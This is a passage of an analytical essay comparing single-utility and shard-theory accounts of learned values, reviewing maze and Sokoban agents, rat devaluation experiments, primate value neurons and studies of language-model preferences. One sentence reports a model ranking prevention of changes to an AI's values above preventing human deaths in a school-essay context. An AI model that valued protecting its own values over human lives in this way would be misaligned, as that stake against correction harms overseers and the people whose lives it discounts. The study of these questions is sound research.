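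Broader training can therefore remove the attraction to the corner, as the reader said, but a small change to the training may not, as Turner said. This result doesn't favor either description. Shard theorists should expect cheese to attract the network in more places if it was rewarded for reaching cheese in more places. Someone who expects a single objective can say that the network learned the right one once its training distinguished cheese from corners.

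The strongest evidence for a single scale of value in small networks comes from Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to reach a particular object in a maze, such as a red cross, and trained most of them on a second object afterward. They then tested every agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 runs per pair, and tried to summarize its choices by giving each object one score:

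P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score(B) − score(A)))

This restricts what an agent can do. If it picks A over B 73 percent of the time, and B over C 73 percent of the time, it has to pick A over C about 88 percent of the time. Brown and Young fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would reach more often in the remaining pairs. The predictions were right for 89.7 percent of those pairs, although the agents had never faced a choice between two objects in training.

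An object's attraction mostly didn't depend on what else was in the maze, which is what we would expect of an agent with one utility function over objects. However, Brown and Young varied only the objects. The mouse's attraction to cheese depended on where the cheese was, and averaging over 100 mazes would hide an effect like that. The scores are also only an as-if representation, and they might be consistent just because some objects are easier to notice. Shape influenced the agents more than color did, and crosses had the strongest effect.

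The agents' training history also affected their choices, as shard theory would predict. After training on a second object, they were still attracted to features of the first. If the two objects shared a feature, such as being red, the agents came to value the second object's new feature much less than they otherwise would have. But a model that ignored the order of training predicted the agents' choices nearly as well as one that included it.

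In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for planning in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Nobody had built a planner into the network, but Bush and colleagues could read from its activations where it was going to push each box. In one case, the network started to form a short route, but that route was blocked, so it switched to a longer one.

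Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that a network of this kind stores its planned routes in 59 of its channels. The routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When the researchers erased what these channels had stored from one step to the next, the share of puzzles the network solved dropped by 57.6 percent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by only 10.5 percent. The researchers could also make the network take a different move of their choosing 86 percent of the time by editing the channels for box movements.

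Turner said that search was probably ruled out for a network like the maze-solver unless its design changed quite a bit. The Sokoban network has a different design, with a memory and layers that information passes through several times before each move. It clearly plans toward an outcome after being trained only by reward, but this is not evidence of a single scale of value, because every box counts the same and there is nothing else to pursue. A more informative puzzle would make the network choose between different kinds of boxes in different rooms.

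### Outcome devaluation in rats

Psychologists can test whether an animal acts because it currently values the result. In an experiment published in 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and gave them another kind for free. They then removed the lever and made one of the foods unpleasant by letting the rats eat it and then injecting them with a drug that causes nausea. For some rats this was the food they had worked for, and for others the free food. Finally, the rats got the lever back, but pressing it no longer produced anything.

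The rats pressed the lever less if the food they had worked for was the one that had become unpleasant. They could not have learned this from the lever, which now gave them nothing, and nausea alone can't explain it, because the other rats had been sick too. They must have learned separately that pressing produces this food and that this food is now bad, and then combined the two. Psychologists call an action like this goal-directed. They call it a habit if the animal keeps doing it as before even though the result has lost its value.

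A year later, Adams found that rats rewarded for many more presses kept pressing for food they no longer wanted. So the same action can be goal-directed early in training and a habit later. This fits shard theory's claim that reinforcement can strengthen both simple reactions and influences that depend on what the animal expects to get.

The procedure, called outcome devaluation, works like the child's complaint about juice to the two drink-choosing programs, but the usual experiment doesn't test whether the food's value differs from place to place. Testing that would require making the food unpleasant in one room and seeing whether the rats still worked for it in another. The experiment also doesn't show that rats value everything on a single scale, since a rat could stop working for a pellet that makes it sick without having a common measure for pellets, water and company.

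### A common scale of value in the brain

Many neuroscientists think the brain compares unlike things, such as apples and oranges, by converting them into a "common currency". They have looked for it mainly in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes. In 2008, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad reported that when monkeys chose between juices, the responses of neurons in this region to the value of one juice generally did not depend on which other juice was on offer.

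The signal for each juice stays the same when the other juices on the menu change, as we would expect if the brain contained an internal utility function. If a monkey always chose the juice with the stronger signal, its preferences could not form a cycle.

However, in 1999 Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz had recorded neurons that responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better, and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, argue that most later findings also show signals that depend on the alternatives. They think the brain can compute values on a common scale when it needs to, but doesn't normally choose this way.

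A defender of the common scale can answer that neurons have a limited range of firing rates and adjust to the values available. Suppose a neuron fires at its maximum rate for the best juice on offer. A juice worth 2 would then produce the maximum rate if the available juices were worth between 0 and 2, but only a fifth of that rate if they were worth between 0 and 10. Only the unit would have changed, while the juice's value stayed the same. This answer works if the rest of the brain corrects for the unit. Otherwise, people should make mistakes when they compare options they learned about in different contexts.

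They do make such mistakes. Hayden and Niv describe a 2015 experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues, in which people learned which of two options gave rewards more often, and which of two other options led to punishment less often. The participants then had to choose between options from different pairs. They tended to prefer the less punishing option to the less rewarding one, although one brought losses and the other gains. Made-up payoffs show how this could happen:

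| Option | Average payoff | Compared with the average of its pair |
|---|---|---|
| More rewarding | +0.75 | +0.25 |
| Less rewarding | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Less punishing | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| More punishing | −0.75 | −0.25 |

Someone who had stored only the last column would make the participants' mistake. Hayden and Niv's alternative explanation is that people learn what to do in each situation without learning what the options are worth. Some reinforcement learning algorithms work this way. One part predicts how much reward to expect in a situation, and another strengthens whichever actions lead to more reward than predicted. If four actions produce 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice, the algorithm may end up always taking the third, with a strength of 1 for that action and 0 for the rest. These strengths don't show that the fourth action is just as good, or that the second is better than the first.

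Both explanations count against the idea that people use a single scale of value everywhere. But learned tendencies to act can't explain all behavior, because when the food became unpleasant, the rats stopped pressing for it before they could have learned not to press.

Hayden and Niv also question whether the signals in the orbitofrontal cortex represent value. The signals might instead reflect attention or which food is on offer. Most experiments use only a few options, so neurons that happened to respond most to the best food and least to the worst would look like value neurons. A better test would be to offer two portions of 0.05 milliliters of juice together and see whether the neurons respond as they do to a single portion of 0.1 milliliters. Hayden and Niv knew of nobody who had done this when they wrote.

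Hayden and Niv also point out that experimenters can change what people choose without changing what the goods are worth, for example by drawing attention to one of them, and that activity in the orbitofrontal cortex then changes too. They take this as evidence against a value signal, but they define value as separate from preference. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived utilities from preferences, so an internal utility function should produce a signal that follows a person's preferences. But if drawing attention to an apple makes someone prefer it, a utility function fits only with fine individuation, which treats the apple as a different option once attention has been drawn to it. Hayden and Niv object that a value that depends on recent events in this way could explain any choice.

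## What experiments on language models show

Researchers can ask a language model to compare thousands of options and record all of its internal activity, which nobody can do with a rat or a monkey. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a single utility function fits the choices of 23 models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, or an asteroid devastating the earth. Each prompt showed two outcomes and asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?", and the model could answer only A or B. They asked most questions ten times, with the outcomes in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each one.

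### One utility function for 500 outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues assumed that the utility of an outcome varies a little each time a model considers it, following a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. This is a random-utility model, and it predicts that

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose a kayak has a mean of 0, a horse 1 and an apartment 2, and every σ is 1. The model should then choose the horse over the kayak 76 percent of the time, the apartment over the horse 76 percent, and the apartment over the kayak 92 percent.

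The fitted utilities predicted new choices better in larger models. Preference cycles also became rarer with size, falling below 1 percent in the largest models, whereas choosing by coin flip would produce a cycle among three options 25 percent of the time. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure with seven newer models and narrower sets of outcomes, and predicted 94 percent of new choices correctly.

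This is a much stronger result than Shah's construction, which fits any behavior. A model gets one mean and one spread for each outcome, and those numbers have to predict comparisons that weren't used to fit them. The larger models also valued lotteries at close to the average utility of their prizes. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest named their highest-utility option more than 60 percent of the time.

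Mazeika and colleagues also looked for the utilities inside the networks. They trained linear probes, which are weighted sums of a network's activations, to predict the mean and spread of each outcome's utility. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. But a probe alone can't show that the network uses this information to choose.

The most widely discussed results in *Utility Engineering* (2025) were exchange rates between lives. GPT-4o appeared willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) questioned this result because the models had no way to answer that two outcomes were equally good. It had a model rate the same countries on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, and the scores became more uniform, but a hierarchy of countries reappeared on a four-point scale without the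 midpoint.

A large exchange rate between lives can also come from a weak preference. Mazeika and colleagues modeled the utility of saving N lives as a·ln(N) + b, fitting a and b separately for each country. Suppose a is 0.2 for both countries, b is 0.46 higher for Japan than for the United States, and every utility has a standard deviation of 1. The model would then choose one Japanese life over one American life only 63 percent of the time. But saving ten American lives would have the same average utility as saving one Japanese life, because 0.2 × ln(10) = 0.46.

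The order of the options also affected the models' answers. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer A whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer B. Mazeika and colleagues think this is how models express indifference when they have to choose. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into a 50–50 split, and utilities fitted to these averages predicted new choices better.

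### Preferences that change with the task

The fitted utilities barely changed when Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into other languages, added typos, relabeled the options or inserted pages of software logs. But they changed a great deal when the prompt told the model to answer as someone else. Llama 3.3 70B's utilities as Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but only 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump. These results show how flexible the network is, but answers given in character are weak evidence about the model's own values.

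In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the task instead. Five models chose between A and B while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, or with no task at all. The models could reason at some length before answering.

In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on traits such as which has "better vibes" or a higher life expectancy. For each model and trait, Trhlik and colleagues compared the choices between every pair of tasks and found a significant difference in 37 percent of these comparisons. With Llama 3.3 70B, they also reworded the question and changed how randomly the model picks its words. Changing the task made a significant difference in 37 percent of tests for this model too, compared with 10 percent for rewording and 5 percent for changing the randomness, which is about what chance would produce.

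The second experiment used 50 outcomes like those in *Utility Engineering*. The overall ranking hardly changed between tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96. A high correlation is expected when the list includes both nuclear war and a cure for Alzheimer's. But 61 percent of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks, and the changes were largest for animals and human lives. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay, but it did this for none of the regions when it had no task.

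Trhlik and colleagues estimated the ratio of two outcomes' utilities in five contexts. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest estimate was 2.47 times the lowest. Some of this difference must be noise, because the highest and lowest of five estimates would differ even if the true ratio were the same in every context. Between two given contexts, the estimates typically differed by a factor of 1.55.

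One utility function therefore predicts choices well when the outcomes differ greatly in value, but context matters more when their values are close. We would expect this if each outcome had a general value plus a smaller adjustment for the context, as in the third drink-choosing program.

It is less clear whether these adjustments are changes in what the model values. Someone who orders coffee for a colleague may still prefer tea, and a model writing a Reddit post may be choosing what it predicts such a post would contain. Trhlik and colleagues leave this question open. They also found that having no task is its own context, in which models hedge more and write more formally. Recent models can often detect when they are being tested, so the test is also a context.

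People's choices shift with framing too. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), people favored breaking a rule in 57 percent of their answers to a set of dilemmas. Adding details about personal relationships raised this by about 12 percentage points. Similar shifts in language models are therefore not evidence that the models have a peculiar kind of value.

### What merged data hide

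Suppose a model chooses A over B 90 percent of the time in news articles and 10 percent of the time in Reddit posts.

| Data | Share of choices that are A |
|---|---|
| News articles only | 90% |
| Reddit posts only | 10% |
| Merged, half from each | 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 10% = 50% |
| Merged, 80 percent from news articles | 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74% |

The language model looks indifferent in the third row and seems to moderately prefer A in the fourth, but neither figure matches its preference in either context. A random-utility model fitted to the third row would give A and B the same mean utility and treat two strong, opposite preferences as noise. Knowing the context would reduce the average information needed to record each choice from 1 bit to 0.47 bits.

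Averaging over the order of the options is the same calculation. This is harmless if a model that always answers A is indifferent between the options. But if the model's preferences change with context, averaging across contexts can remove the context-dependence that a shard theorist is looking for. It can also produce cycles, as majority voting did for the board whose three directors each had a consistent ranking.

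Merging can also make choices look more orderly. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two moral violations was worse. The stories covered seven kinds of violation, including physical harm and disloyalty, at six levels of severity. Each model made one set of choices for each severity level in each of the two orders of presentation, giving 12 sets per model and 60 in all.

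In 36 of the 60 sets, the more likely choices formed a consistent ranking. Coin flips would produce a consistent ranking of seven items only about once in 400 attempts. But the ranking often depended on which story came first. In one of Grok's sets, swapping the order of the stories reversed 18 of the 21 comparisons.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models had a clear ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, this ranking matched none of the sets that went into it. Wasson and colleagues call it an artifact of averaging, which may be too harsh because they averaged over severity and presentation order at once. If a model favors whichever story comes first only when it is nearly indifferent, averaging over the two orders could reveal its ranking better than either order alone.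 The models also had to answer without reasoning first.

### One ranking or several

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tests whether several rankings predict a model's choices better than a single ranking. Seven models compared 50 items in each of four tasks, judging which joke was funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which city had more people and which isotope had the longer half-life.

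The choices were more inconsistent than a single ranking with equally noisy scores could explain, even when the wording and the order of options stayed the same. *Utility Engineering*'s formula allows some scores to be noisier than others, so this inconsistency doesn't rule it out. A true cycle would rule it out, because under the formula the outcome with the higher mean score always wins more than half the time. Chawla and colleagues give an example of a cycle from GPT-OSS 20B, which sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

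They then fitted a model with up to five rankings. For each answer, the model draws one ranking at random and chooses by it, with some noise. In most cases, it predicted new pairs at least as well as a single ranking did, with the largest gains on the car dilemmas and the half-lives. The number of rankings needed varied widely. Gemma 4 31B needed only one for the car dilemmas but about three for the jokes.

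Having several rankings is some evidence against a single utility function, but it doesn't show that a model has several values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and forty-first in the ranking it used most. This presumably reflects confused knowledge of Denver's size rather than several values concerning it. The model also switches between rankings at random, so a shard theorist would still have to show which inputs activate which ranking.

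Wasson and colleagues also found that a mixture of rankings could explain their data in only 13 of the 60 sets. Suppose a model chooses x over y 90 percent of the time and y over z 90 percent of the time. If it draws a ranking for each answer, at least 80 percent of those rankings must place x above z. A mixture therefore can't explain a model that chooses x over z only 60 percent of the time, even though the model's majority choices are transitive. So a mixture can predict choices better than a single ranking and still be the wrong explanation, though the two studies used different models and questions.

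How often cycles occur also depends on the task. When models judged which of two long answers to a question was better, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found cycles in 4.7 percent of tests for GPT-4o, 12.2 percent for Llama 4 and 15.3 percent for Gemini 2.5. Two decent answers are probably harder to rank consistently than two very different things. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) tested ten Llama models on choices between gambles. Only the chat and instruct versions violated transitivity, so the additional training they had received may have made their choices less consistent.

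### Whether errors become more systematic

A system that pursues the wrong goal should keep making the same kind of mistake. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by giving models each question at least 30 times and splitting their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much the answers scatter. The share of the error that comes from variance is 0 if a model always makes the same mistake, and approaches 1 as its mistakes become completely inconsistent.

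This share rose as models reasoned longer or took more actions. This held for Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Even on the same question, a model's longer attempts were less consistent than its shorter ones. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but tended to make less consistent errors on the hardest.

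Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. However, the share of error due to variance can rise while a model becomes less random. If bias² falls from 0.09 to 0.01 and variance from 0.03 to 0.01, total error falls from 0.12 to 0.02, but the share due to variance rises from 25 to 50 percent. In one experiment, they trained networks to imitate an optimizer, and bias fell faster than variance as the networks grew. They interpret this as learning the right objective before learning to pursue it reliably. Such a network could be described as having a single goal that it pursues unreliably.

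The tasks also had clear correct answers, and Hägele and colleagues warn that bias could dominate when developers train a model on a badly specified objective. Variance does not measure context-dependence. Ben always drinks coffee at work and tea at home, but he looks erratic if someone merges the two records. Some of the measured variance may also come from merging different contexts, because on two of the tests each attempt came with a different set of worked examples.

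### Choosing an outcome and working for it

A utility function that predicts a model's choices may not affect how hard the model works. Zhou and Ackerman had models write essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures for a competition. They told each model that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its entry won. This outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of the model's own ranking. Three other models judged which of two entries was better, without seeing what the sponsor had promised.

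| First prompt | Second prompt | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Urged to do well | Not urged | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

The result in the first row is indistinguishable from chance. The models could write better when urged to, but didn't do so to get outcomes they had said they preferred. In Turner's terms, their utilities seem to be a yardstick for comparing options when someone asks, rather than a target they work toward.

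The experiment does not rule out a weaker kind of motivation. Most of the promised outcomes were lives saved in various groups, so even the low-ranked ones were good. The models did write worse when winning would fund something harmful, which shows that a promised outcome can affect quality. Shard theorists could attribute this to an aversion that becomes active when a prompt mentions harm. Someone who prefers utility functions could reply that only large differences in utility affect effort. Researchers could test these explanations by promising outcomes from the whole range of a single scale and checking whether quality falls gradually or only when harm appears. Zhou and Ackerman also cite earlier work in which models' donation advice and refusals did follow their measured preferences.

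### A preference vector shared by several personas

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for a representation that drives a model's choices. They had Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B choose which of two tasks to carry out, such as solving a math problem or writing a story. From these choices, they fitted a utility to each task. A linear probe predicted the utilities of new tasks from the models' activations, with correlations of 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. They call the probe's weights a preference vector.

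Adding the vector to Gemma's activations at the words describing one task, and subtracting it at the words describing the other, changed which task Gemma chose. It chose the first task between 1 and 99 percent of the time, depending on the direction and strength of the edit. A random vector of the same size had no effect. This is stronger evidence than *Utility Engineering*'s probes provide, because changing the signal changed the choice. The same method did not work in Qwen.

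Gilg and colleagues then had Gemma adopt six personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and a sadist. The sadist's utilities correlated at −0.15 with those of the default assistant. The probe was trained only on the assistant, but its scores correlated at +0.24 with the sadist's utilities. This correlation is weak, but it would have been negative if the probe had tracked only what the assistant likes. Editing with the assistant's vector also moved the choices of all six personas, on average from about 5 to 95 percent.

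The personas therefore share part of the mechanism that turns preferences into choices, though each gives tasks different values. This can be described as one utility function, u(task, persona). But program B, which has a separate table for each place, would also pass the editing test, because raising whichever number it is currently reading would steer it at home, at school and at the park. So the experiment doesn't show whether the personas also share the values that feed into this mechanism.

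The vector carried over less well when the persona came from additional training. Gilg and colleagues trained a version of Qwen to be a sadist, and the assistant's probe had a correlation of −0.10 with the sadist's utilities. The sadist's probe had a correlation of +0.05 with the assistant's utilities. But in the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, a probe carried over to eleven characters created by training. It is unclear whether the difference comes from the size of the model, the persona or the training.

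### How to test whether contexts share values

To distinguish one utility function that takes context as an input from several separate values, researchers would have to change a value in one context and look for an effect in another, as in the test that distinguished programs A and B.

The outcomes the model chooses between should be the same in every context, as the picnic drinks were for Anna and Ben. For example, a model could decide which of several charities will receive a donation next week, sometimes while writing a news article and sometimes while writing a Reddit post. The researchers would measure its preferences separately in each context and then train it, using only news articles, to value one charity less.

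The share of the change that carried over to Reddit posts would measure how far the two contexts share a value for the charity. The training must not suggest that the charity is a fraud, since that belief could spread to every context even if the values were separate. The researchers should also check that the model's utilities for the other charities stay the same, in case the training has changed its answers in general.

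A further test would let the model choose what to write, with a different donation attached to each option. A utility function over charities and contexts ranks every combination of writing task and donation, so the model's choices should be transitive and shouldn't depend on what it was writing when it received the offer. Separate values for each context don't imply such a ranking.

Mazeika and colleagues showed that training can change a model's choices. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly rose from 73 to 91 percent on new questions in the same A-or-B format. If the new preferences disappeared when the model was writing a news article, that would be evidence that its answers to A-or-B questions come from values specific to that context.
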